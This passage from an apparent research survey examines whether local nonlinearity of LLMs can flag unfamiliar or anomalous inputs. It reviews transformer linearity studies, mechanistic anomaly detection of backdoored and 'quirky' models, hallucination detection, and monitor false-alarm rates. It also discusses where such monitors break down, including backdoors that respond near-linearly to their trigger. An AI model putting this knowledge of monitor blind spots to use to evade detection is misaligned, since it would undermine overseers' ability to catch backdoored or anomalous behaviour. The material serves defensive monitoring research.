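With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the method had an AUROC of 98.0% and missed 7.9% of OOD images when 95% of ID images passed. The energy score without the intervention had an AUROC of 94.6% and missed 26.6%. Removing the sensitive features therefore helps, but these results do not show whether the tangent is less accurate for OOD images, because the detector discards the tangent's error.

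Running the later layers on the altered features would give the exact logits, and subtracting y′ from them would give the Taylor remainder. Gu and colleagues argue that this remainder is small when the change in the features is limited, but they do not use it as a score. Using it would require one more pass through the later layers per input.

They also claim that gradients point in consistent directions around an ID image and in conflicting directions around an OOD one, which is close to the hypothesis. An affine function has the same gradient everywhere, so conflicting gradients of a single logit would be direct evidence that the logit is not affine there. Their illustration plots gradients as arrows for many CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, and the arrows are larger and more scattered for the house numbers. But each arrow is the gradient of the logit for the class the network predicted,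 so the arrows would scatter when neighbouring images received different predictions, even if the later layers were affine. Measuring the gradient of one fixed logit around each image would remove this ambiguity.

Turning the method into a direct test would require choosing the layer carefully. If only affine operations follow it, such as average pooling and the final layer of a ResNet, the tangent is exact and every input scores zero. The step size also needs control. Setting a feature to zero moves it by its full value, so the step is longer for inputs with large features, and their remainders could be larger for that reason alone. Steps of a fixed length would avoid this.

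BLOOD and MSP could serve as the slope and confidence baselines for such a test, although Mahalanobis distance is a stronger baseline, at least on text. Researchers would have to decide before the test whether high or low scores trigger the alarm, since the local score can reverse far from the training data.

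## How linear large language models are

Linear-approximation error would be harder to test directly on a large language model than on an image classifier. To flag a prompt as unusual, a monitor needs a baseline for how far the model departs from linearity on ordinary prompts. The measurements here come from open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### What makes a transformer nonlinear

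A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. Transformer layers then update these vectors, which are the model's activations. Each layer computes a contribution c(x) from the activation x and outputs x + c(x). The addition is linear, so all the nonlinearity comes from c, which contains attention, feed-forward and normalisation steps.

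Attention mixes information from different tokens by computing

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where the matrices Q, K and V are linear functions of the normalised token vectors and d is a fixed size. If the softmax weights were constant, the result would be linear in V. But the weights depend on the same vectors, so attention multiplies one function of the input by another.

The feed-forward part of many models uses gated units, which multiply Swish(Wx) by Zx entry by entry, where W and Z are weight matrices, Swish(z) = z·σ(z) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z, Swish(z) is nearly z, so the unit's output is nearly a product of two linear functions and grows quadratically. Unlike a ReLU network, such a unit does not become affine far from the data.

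Normalisation keeps the inputs to these units bounded. A common version, RMSNorm, divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Doubling the activation leaves the result unchanged. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the activation's length therefore doesn't affect the output of the attention and feed-forward parts.

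Normalisation looks more or less nonlinear depending on the direction of the step. A step that only lengthens x leaves the output unchanged, as the tangent predicts. If the step is at right angles to x and the learned constants are all equal, the tangent's error is 5% of the true change for a step one tenth as long as x, 26% for a step half as long, and 54% for a step of equal length.

### What counts as near a prompt

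Local nonlinearity is defined within a radius of an input, but a prompt has no neighbours at arbitrarily small distances. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but a token can only be replaced by another token, whose embedding is a fixed distance away. A small edit, such as deleting "not", can also reverse a prompt's meaning. Golden (2025) notes in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* that prompts sample the embedding space only at discrete points, and sees no obvious need to explore the space between them.

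Most tests therefore perturb the vectors inside the model. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, add random vectors of a fixed length to the embeddings because they cannot control the size of a change to the text. But no text produces most of the resulting vectors, so the model may be nonlinear there in ways that never affect its answers. Stepping from one prompt's activation to another's avoids this problem, but the experimenter cannot choose the step's length.

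### The error within one layer

Patrawala and colleagues study a pattern in which a layer partly reverses what the previous layer has just added. Before using Jacobians to analyse it, they checked how well the tangent predicts a layer's response. Their measure is

err(Δ) = ‖c(x + Δ) − c(x) − JΔ‖ / ‖c(x + Δ) − c(x)‖,

where J is the Jacobian of the contribution c. The numerator is the length of the Taylor remainder and the denominator is the length of the actual change. The step Δ was α times the previous layer's contribution, with α between −0.5 and 0.5.

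The experiments in the paper mainly use Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Across 46 Jacobians, chosen at random from cases where the reversal occurs, the error was consistently around 5% when the absolute value of α was below 0.1. Patrawala and colleagues list only multiples of 0.1 for α, so the 5% probably describes steps of 0.1. For a smooth function, halving a small step would roughly halve the relative error.

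These steps are small because one layer's contribution is only part of the activation. If the contribution is a fifth as long as the activation, a tenth of it is a 2% step. Normalisation alone would cause an error of at most about 2% for a step of that size, so most of the 5% error would have to come from attention and the gated units. The test also covers only one direction per case, and the layer could be less linear in others.

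The percentage also depends on whether the denominator includes the residual connection, the path that carries x past the layer unchanged. Suppose a layer cancels 90% of a perturbation, and the tangent predicts this cancellation with a 5% error. The error is then 4.5% of the perturbation but 45% of the change in the layer's output, because only 10% of the perturbation remains there. This concern is realistic, since Patrawala and colleagues found that many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's contribution are almost fully cancelled.

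### Slopes across prompts

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compare a layer's Jacobians at different prompts. They want to steer a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations, using a steering rule computed once and reused for every prompt. This works best if each layer's Jacobian barely changes between prompts.

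They treat each layer as a function of the last token's activation. For each Jacobian, they find the m output directions in which the layer responds most strongly, stored as the columns of U, with the strengths in a diagonal matrix Σ. The similarity of two Jacobians, 1 and 2, is

sim = ‖(U₁Σ₁)ᵀ U₂Σ₂‖* / (‖Σ₁‖ ‖Σ₂‖),

where ‖·‖* adds up a matrix's singular values and ‖Σ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared strengths. The score runs from 0 to 1.

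Fifty Jacobians were sampled at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. With prompts on assorted topics, their similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. With prompts about clouds alone, similarity was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. The same general pattern was reported for Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B.

An affine layer would score 1 for every pair of prompts, so the middle layers' slopes clearly change from prompt to prompt. Part of this change may come from the earlier tokens, which affect attention, so the layer could still be close to linear when only the last token's activation changes.

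A high score is weaker evidence of linearity, because the formula leaves out the input directions and the signs. The function |x| has slope −1 on one side of zero and 1 on the other, yet these slopes have a similarity of 1. Two Jacobians that respond to entirely different inputs can also score 1 if they produce the same outputs.

The steering method's success is also only weak evidence that large language models are close to linear. The method cut the share of Gemma-2-2B's continuations that were toxic from 4.16% to 0.18%. But it measures the activation at every layer and adjusts for any deviation, so it can work even with an inaccurate linear model. A simpler controller that used the same targets but no Jacobians reached 0.80%. On Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.22% and 0.28%.

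### Errors over many layers

Skifstad and colleagues also derive how linearisation errors accumulate. Let δₖ be the difference between the actual activation at layer k and a reference activation. It evolves as

δₖ₊₁ = (Aₖ − Kₖ)δₖ + rₖ − εₖ.

Here Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian at the reference, Kₖ is the steering correction and rₖ is the Taylor remainder. The term εₖ arises because the reference is an average over prompts, which no single run of the model follows exactly. Each remainder enters at one layer and is then multiplied by the matrices of all later layers. Earlier errors therefore fade if those matrices shrink vectors and grow if they stretch them.

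To bound the total, they assume that ‖rₖ‖ is at most ½Lₖ‖δₖ‖², and estimate Lₖ as the largest value of 2‖rₖ‖/‖δₖ‖² in a sample of runs. In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. Since Lₖ is the largest value sampled, a new prompt could produce a larger one. The runs also included the steering correction, which pulls the activation back towards the reference. A monitor would usually watch an unsteered model, where Kₖ is zero and errors may fade more slowly or grow.

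According to Jaca and colleagues, attention and the feed-forward layers expand perturbations, while normalisation and the residual connection counteract the expansion. This describes amplification, not nonlinearity, but it is relevant to whether linearisation errors grow once they arise.

Suppose each of 32 layers adds an error equal to 5% of the original perturbation, and later layers pass it on unchanged. The total error is 28% of the perturbation if the errors point in unrelated directions, and 160% if they all point the same way.

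### Moving single neurons and groups of neurons

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested whether a model's final output responds linearly to individual neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. They gave seven models prompts, such as one asking for the capital of Japan, shifted one neuron's activation in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They called a neuron linear if the absolute correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts between −2 and 2.

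By this standard, 97% of the sampled neurons were linear in Llama2-7B and 92% in Llama2-70B, but only 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other four models, between 92% and 95% were linear. The correlations were weaker in all seven models over wider ranges of shifts, up to 10 in either direction.

The standard is lenient enough that the function x + 0.3x² passes, although its slope rises from −0.2 to 2.2 over the range. Llama2-7B also has about 350,000 feed-forward neurons, so shifting one of them is a very small step in the space of activations, and almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough step. Zhao and colleagues explain their results in the same way.

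Shifting many neurons at once is a harder test of linearity than shifting one. In BERT-base and Llama2-7B, researchers shifted up to 4,096 random neurons together and predicted the effect by adding up the neurons' separate effects. With shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as more neurons were shifted, but stayed at 0.7 or above. With shifts of up to 2, it stayed above 0.8 for BERT-base but only above 0.5 for Llama2-7B, even though 4,096 neurons are just over 1% of that model's total.

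They also compared each neuron's fitted slope with its gradient at the unshifted activation. If the response were linear, the two would be equal. For BERT-base the correlation was −0.89, and multiplying each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation raised it to 0.9998. Curvature is unlikely to cause such a consistent sign flip, but the flip would make sense if the experiment had shifted the magnitude of each activation rather than its signed value. With the same correction, the correlation was only 0.59 to 0.81 for the four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Either the gradient at the unshifted activation often differed substantially from the slope over the range, or rounding errors distorted some very small gradients.

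### The detached Jacobian

Golden's title calls language models "locally linear", but in a different sense from the one used here. Golden's method computes the terms that make a transformer nonlinear for one prompt, then treats them as constants when differentiating. These terms are the softmax weights in attention, the divisor in normalisation, and the factor Swish(Wx) in a gated unit. With them fixed, the output is linear in the embeddings. The matrix of this linear map is the "detached Jacobian" J⁺, and multiplying J⁺ by the prompt's embeddings reproduces the model's output vector.

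Golden tested models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. With 32-bit arithmetic, the reconstruction error was about a millionth of the output's standard deviation. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings did not reproduce the output.

The function x·σ(x) shows why the two matrices differ. At x = 1, σ(x) is 0.731. Freezing it gives the linear map 0.731x, which passes through the origin and matches the function at 1. The true slope at 1 also includes the change in σ, so it is

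σ(1) + 1·σ(1)(1 − σ(1)) = 0.928.

The table shows what each approximation predicts as x moves away from 1.

| x | x·σ(x) | Frozen map | Tangent at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 1.5 | 1.226 | 1.097 | 1.195 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

At x = 1.1, the frozen map's error is about 14 times the tangent's. The frozen and true slopes can even have opposite signs, as at x = −2, where the frozen slope is 0.12 and the true slope is −0.09. Golden states that the detached Jacobian holds only at the exact prompt it was computed for, and would be extremely different a short distance away.

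The reconstruction error cannot be used as a monitoring signal because it is zero by construction. Any function of the form x·g(x) equals its frozen map at the chosen input, however much g varies elsewhere. The remaining millionth is rounding error, so a monitor that scored prompts by it would be measuring the precision of the arithmetic.

The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction error does measure nonlinearity, since it is not guaranteed to be zero. If the model maps all-zero embeddings to a zero output, this error has the same size as the Taylor remainder for a step from the prompt's embeddings to zero. That step is very large and ends at a point that no text produces. Golden plots the error for only one sentence, about a bridge, and does not compare familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

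### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

In an appendix, Skifstad and colleagues repeated their tests with two kinds of unusual prompt: naturally shifted ones, such as Japanese text measured against a reference built from prompts about code, and adversarial ones written to elicit harmful answers. In both cases the bound on the accumulated error became looser, which they attribute to larger linearisation errors, but the actual deviation from the reference remained stable. Jacobians were more alike within each set of prompts than between sets, although those from different sets were still somewhat similar.

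This result agrees with the hypothesis that networks are less linear on unfamiliar inputs. It concerns linearisation error itself, whereas BLOOD's results on text classifiers concern slope. But the results include no scores for individual prompts and no AUROC, so they do not show how many unusual prompts a monitor would catch.

Distance may also explain the result, because the tangent was taken at the reference. A Japanese prompt's activations are probably further from a code reference than another code prompt's are, and a tangent usually becomes less accurate with distance even if the model is equally curved everywhere. The length of δₖ might then separate the prompts just as well, without computing any Jacobians. A cleaner test would take the tangent at each prompt's own activations and use steps of one fixed length.

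These prompts are out-of-distribution relative to the code prompts, but perhaps not relative to the models' training data, which very likely included Japanese text.

### Where the signal breaks down

In a strongly nonlinear model, ordinary prompts already have high scores. If those scores also vary widely, they could hide the increase caused by an unfamiliar prompt, though this is an inference. Suppose an unfamiliar prompt adds 0.1 to the score, and scores for both kinds of prompt are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If ordinary scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, AUROC is above 99.9%. If the average and standard deviation are both ten times larger, AUROC falls to 64%. A high but steady level would not hide the increase, so an operator needs to know how much scores vary across ordinary prompts.

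Depth could make this worse for a test of the whole model. Salfati measured errors building up when affine maps replaced successive blocks. Those maps were fitted rather than tangents, so we can only infer that tangent errors build up similarly. If they do, the tangent of the full model may predict almost nothing except for tiny steps. When the predicted and actual changes have equal length and unrelated directions, the relative error is about 140% for every prompt, so the score can't distinguish between prompts. Testing one layer at a time would avoid this buildup but miss effects that appear only when several layers interact.

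The global residual has a similar weakness. Whipp measured R² values as low as 0.22 for single feed-forward blocks, so in some blocks one affine fit explains little of the variance in the output. The residual then mostly reflects how unusual the output is, which a monitor can measure without the fit. Whipp did not test detection, so the claim that this would weaken an alarm is again an inference.

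Linearity's dependence on layer and step size is better established. Skifstad and colleagues measured different slope similarities in early, middle and late layers, and Zhao and colleagues measured weaker linearity for larger shifts. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer's reversal of the previous contribution grew roughly in line with that contribution at first but began to weaken once they added more than about twice the original amount. Cosine similarity, their measure of the reversal, can rise and then fall even for an affine layer, so this last result is only suggestive.

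An operator would therefore need a separate threshold for each combination of layer and step size. With 32 layers and five step sizes, each prompt would have 160 scores. If each score had a false alarm rate of 1% and the scores were independent, 80% of ordinary prompts would set off at least one alarm. The operator would have to combine the scores into one and use held-out ordinary prompts to set a threshold for the combined score.

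## Unexpected behaviour on ordinary-looking inputs

A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs can miss failures in which the input looks ordinary but the model responds to it for an unusual reason. For example, a backdoored model behaves normally until its hidden trigger appears, such as a short phrase in a routine request. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch such cases by examining the model's internal workings.

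### The diamond and the cameras

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. In the trusted data, the diamond appears to stay in the vault only when it does stay there. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture alone would not reveal the theft. ARC proposes explaining how the model arrives at this prediction on the trusted data, then testing whether the explanation still holds for the new input.

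An input is anomalous here if the model handles it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself looks unusual. The global residual would be a crude version of ARC's test, with the affine map as the explanation and the residual as the part of the output that the map doesn't explain. This version is crude because the map describes only a trend in the outputs, not the steps that produce them. ARC had no adequate formal definition of an explanation when it published the proposal, and experiments have used statistical substitutes.

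### Quirky language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such substitutes on models trained to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned a character with an "Alice-like" name and to follow a fallible rule if the name was "Bob-like". The questions covered arithmetic, science, city populations, the sentiment of texts and several other topics. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Llama 3.1 8B.

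An earlier version of the datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Their trusted examples were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and their test examples were hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. A good detector therefore had to respond to the change of mode, but not to the new names or the greater difficulty.

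The detectors used many internal features, the simplest of which were the activations. Attribution features estimated how much the answer would change if an attention head's output were different. Probe-shift features estimated how much such changes would mislead a classifier trained to predict the model's answer. Other detectors used a probe for common misconceptions or measured how far the answer moved when the prompt suggested that the answer was no.

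The scoring rules included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. A third rule, quantum entropy, also uses a batch of unlabelled test examples, so it can't flag the first anomaly as it arrives. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over datasets.

| Feature and scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
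|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | 93.6 | 79.1 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 81.6 | 74.1 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 85.0 | 73.0 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 82.7 | 63.9 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| Misconception probe | 64.2 | not reported |
| Rephrased prompt | 50.6 | not reported |

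No detector worked across all models and tasks. On the arithmetic datasets, the average over detectors was between 86% and 97% for both models. On city populations it was 91% for Mistral but 49% for Llama, and on sentiment it was close to chance for both. Llama had not learned the two modes properly on some datasets, which left little to detect. But it had learned them on populations and sentiment, so the detectors missed a real change in behaviour on those two datasets. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

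A detector of unusual mechanisms also flags correct answers. On questions where the fallible rule gives the right answer, quantum entropy reached 92.6% on Mistral, compared with 96.4% on questions where the two characters disagree. Flagging these correct answers is a success by ARC's definition, but an operator who wants to anticipate errors would count them as false alarms.

### Features that relied on a linear approximation

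The attribution and probe-shift features relied on a linear approximation of the model. Finding the exact effect of replacing a head's output a with a + δ requires running the model again for every head. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from one gradient:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)ᵀδ,

where M is a score such as the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". This is the tangent's prediction. The detectors used the prediction and discarded its error, the Taylor remainder, so they did not measure distance from linearity. Another version used the length of the gradient, which is a measure of slope. In EleutherAI's earlier results on Mistral, it reached an AUROC of only 68.8% with quantum entropy. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, no attribution-based method consistently beat detectors that use activations alone.

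The discarded error can be large. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated effects with exact ones and found an R² of 0.27. The estimates were typically about twice the true effects. In the outlier they examined, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its replacement, which the tangent at the starting point did not reflect.

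Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a score for when to distrust such an estimate:

|δᵀHδ| / (2|∇Mᵀδ|),

where H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation. This is approximately the Taylor remainder divided by the tangent's prediction, so it does measure local nonlinearity. A value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is no substitute, because its correlation with the curvature of the whole downstream response was only 0.04.

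Zhang and Wang use the score to decide which estimates to correct, not which inputs to flag. Computing it for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts would test the hypothesis directly and would take roughly one extra backward pass per attention head. The steps δ would need a fixed length, as in a direct test on images, because otherwise the score could simply reflect longer steps.

### Comparing inputs through the weights

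*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results on backdoors without using activations. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the loss on each input responds, using the model's own answer as the label. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The method flags an input if its losses correlate weakly with those of trusted inputs.

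In one test, the model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The method detected these prompts with an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 55.4% for Mahalanobis distance on activations. It also separated the two characters perfectly on quirky addition. This addition test was easier than Johnston and colleagues', because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the detector could compare test inputs with each other. On standard out-of-distribution image benchmarks, the version that scores inputs one at a time was competitive but did not beat the best baselines, so a method that detects unusual mechanisms does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs well.

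These results provide little evidence about distance from linearity. To a first approximation, the correlation compares the gradients of two losses with respect to the weights, and emphasizes directions in which the trusted loss is flat. It does not measure how nonlinearly the network's output changes with its input.

### Hallucination detection as OOD detection

A language model can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary question without any trigger. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each next token as a classification, applies two out-of-distribution scores to it, and counts any incorrect response as a hallucination. The questions in each test come from a single benchmark, so the scores have to separate wrong answers from right ones rather than unfamiliar questions from familiar ones.

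Both scores use the feature vector z that enters the model's last layer, which computes the logit of token v as wᵥᵀz + bᵥ. NCI measures how closely z, after subtracting an estimate of the average training feature, points along the weight vector of the top token c. In the Llama model they tested, the biases are zero and the estimated average is zero too, so NCI reduces to

w_cᵀz / ‖z‖,

the highest logit divided by the length of the features. The other score, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before another token v overtook the top one. That distance is the gap between the two logits divided by ‖w_c − wᵥ‖. fDBD divides it by the length of the centred features and averages over the likeliest alternatives. For both scores, the detector averages over all the tokens in the response, and a low average raises the alarm.

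The table gives AUROC in per cent on commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and AQuA). The last column gives the best score among ten other methods, some of which compare several sampled answers.

| Model | Task | NCI | fDBD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSQA | 66.1 | 69.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 76.3 | 76.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AQuA | 74.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
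| Qwen-2.5-7B | CSQA | 71.6 | 72.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 75.8 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AQuA | 78.2 | 78.2 | 74.2 |

The scores add less than a millisecond per token and need no training, but the gains are modest. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions with very short answers.

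Both scores describe where z lies relative to the weights of the last layer, which is affine, so neither measures nonlinearity. They would vary between inputs even if the whole model were affine. Liu and colleagues mention their earlier finding that noise in the intermediate layers disturbs hallucinated responses more than correct ones. This comes closer to measuring nonlinearity, but the difference could reflect a steep slope or a narrow lead for the top token, without any unusual nonlinearity.

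### Does an unusual mechanism bend the function?

There is a reasonable argument that it should. A different mechanism may engage different units, and in a ReLU network a different set of active units generally means a different local map. Suppose a network computes

f = s + 10·max(0, t − 1),

where s is the ordinary score and t is the strength of a trigger, normally 0. With a radius of 0.5 along t, the symmetric gap is 0 for ordinary inputs and 2 at t = 1.1, where the backdoor has just switched on. A local test would catch it. At t = 2 the backdoor has ten times as much effect on the output, but the crease is out of reach and the gap is 0 again. An affine map fitted to ordinary inputs would ignore t, so the global residual would be 10 there. A check for unusual values of t would raise the same alarm.

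The mechanism can also change completely while the bending stays the same. EleutherAI suggests that a quirky model might compute both characters' answers and choose between them at the end. A simple version is

f = ca + (1 − c)b,

where a and b are the two answers and c is 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. The slope with respect to a is 1 in Alice's mode and 0 in Bob's, so the local map changes. Yet the Taylor remainder for a step (δa, δb, δc) is δc(δa − δb) at every input. A detector that compares Jacobians could tell the modes apart, but one that measures local nonlinearity could not.

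Wrong answers can also involve little nonlinearity. In the quirky addition task that Keenan and colleagues describe, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. For sums from 10 to 89, Bob's rule is x + y + 10, which is affine and exactly as linear as correct addition. Correct multiplication is nonlinear. At 12 × 14, raising both numbers by 1 and lowering both by 1 gives a symmetric gap of 1. A monitor of these functions would therefore flag the right product and pass the wrong sum. A network may compute them differently internally, so this doesn't predict the scores of a real model. Hard but correct reasoning may also depend on many interactions between tokens, each of which is a source of nonlinearity.

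Backdoors may be fairly linear. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examined linearity as a property of 14 backdoor attacks. If a network responds almost linearly to its trigger, a monitor that flags large departures from linearity will miss the attack.

An unusual mechanism may well change the local map, but this does not necessarily increase the distance from linearity, nor does a high value necessarily mean that the answer is wrong.

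### False alarms when failures are rare

Even an informative score can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 95% of bad inputs and 20% of good ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 19,980 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 20,075 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 211.

If the scores of good and bad inputs are normally distributed with equal spread, this detector would have an AUROC of 96%, higher than any average in the quirky-model table. Raising the threshold would make each alarm more likely to be correct, but the detector would miss more bad inputs.

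| False alarm rate | Bad inputs detected | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 1 in 211 |
| 1% | 56% | 1 in 19 |
| 0.1% | 27% | 1 in 5 |

A detector's alarms are more often correct when the failures it looks for are common. Under the same assumptions, a hallucination detector with an AUROC of 78% catches 60% of wrong answers at a 20% false alarm rate. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, half of its alarms are correct.

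### Setting thresholds and combining scores

Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that gives the desired false alarm rate on trusted data, or adjusting it as new scores arrive. The first option needs a lot of data when failures are rare. Their language-model experiments used 313 trusted texts, so even a threshold at the highest trusted score corresponds to a false alarm rate of roughly 0.3%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% would take thousands of texts. If the trusted data contain only easy questions, as in the quirky experiments, harder but legitimate questions could cause far more false alarms than the operator planned for. An adaptive threshold could correct for this, but it could also adapt to bad inputs if they kept arriving.

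Combining scores can do more if their errors differ. Two independent monitors like the one in the example would catch 90% of bad inputs, with a false alarm rate of 4%, if an alarm required both to agree. About 1 alarm in 45 would be correct. Requiring five such monitors to agree would still catch 77% of bad inputs, and about 70% of the alarms would be correct.

In practice, scores are rarely so independent. Johnston and colleagues found that activation-based detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers. Attribution-based detectors followed a somewhat different pattern, but adding them did not help. In EleutherAI's results with Mahalanobis distance, activations alone had an AUROC of 87.1%, compared with 85.0% when the two sets of features were joined and 84.3% when their scores were averaged. A measure of distance from linearity would have to improve on the activation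 score in the same kind of comparison.

Keenan and colleagues also propose running a fast monitor on every input and a slower one only on those it flags. Their method takes about 12 seconds per text on a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. For the 100,000 inputs in the example, checking only the flagged ones would cut the method's running time from 333 hours to 67 on one GPU. The slower monitor would never check the five bad inputs that the fast one missed. A local linearity test, which needs around 20 forward passes, could also serve as the slower monitor if it separates good inputs from bad ones among those already flagged. An AUROC measured on all inputs would not show whether it does.
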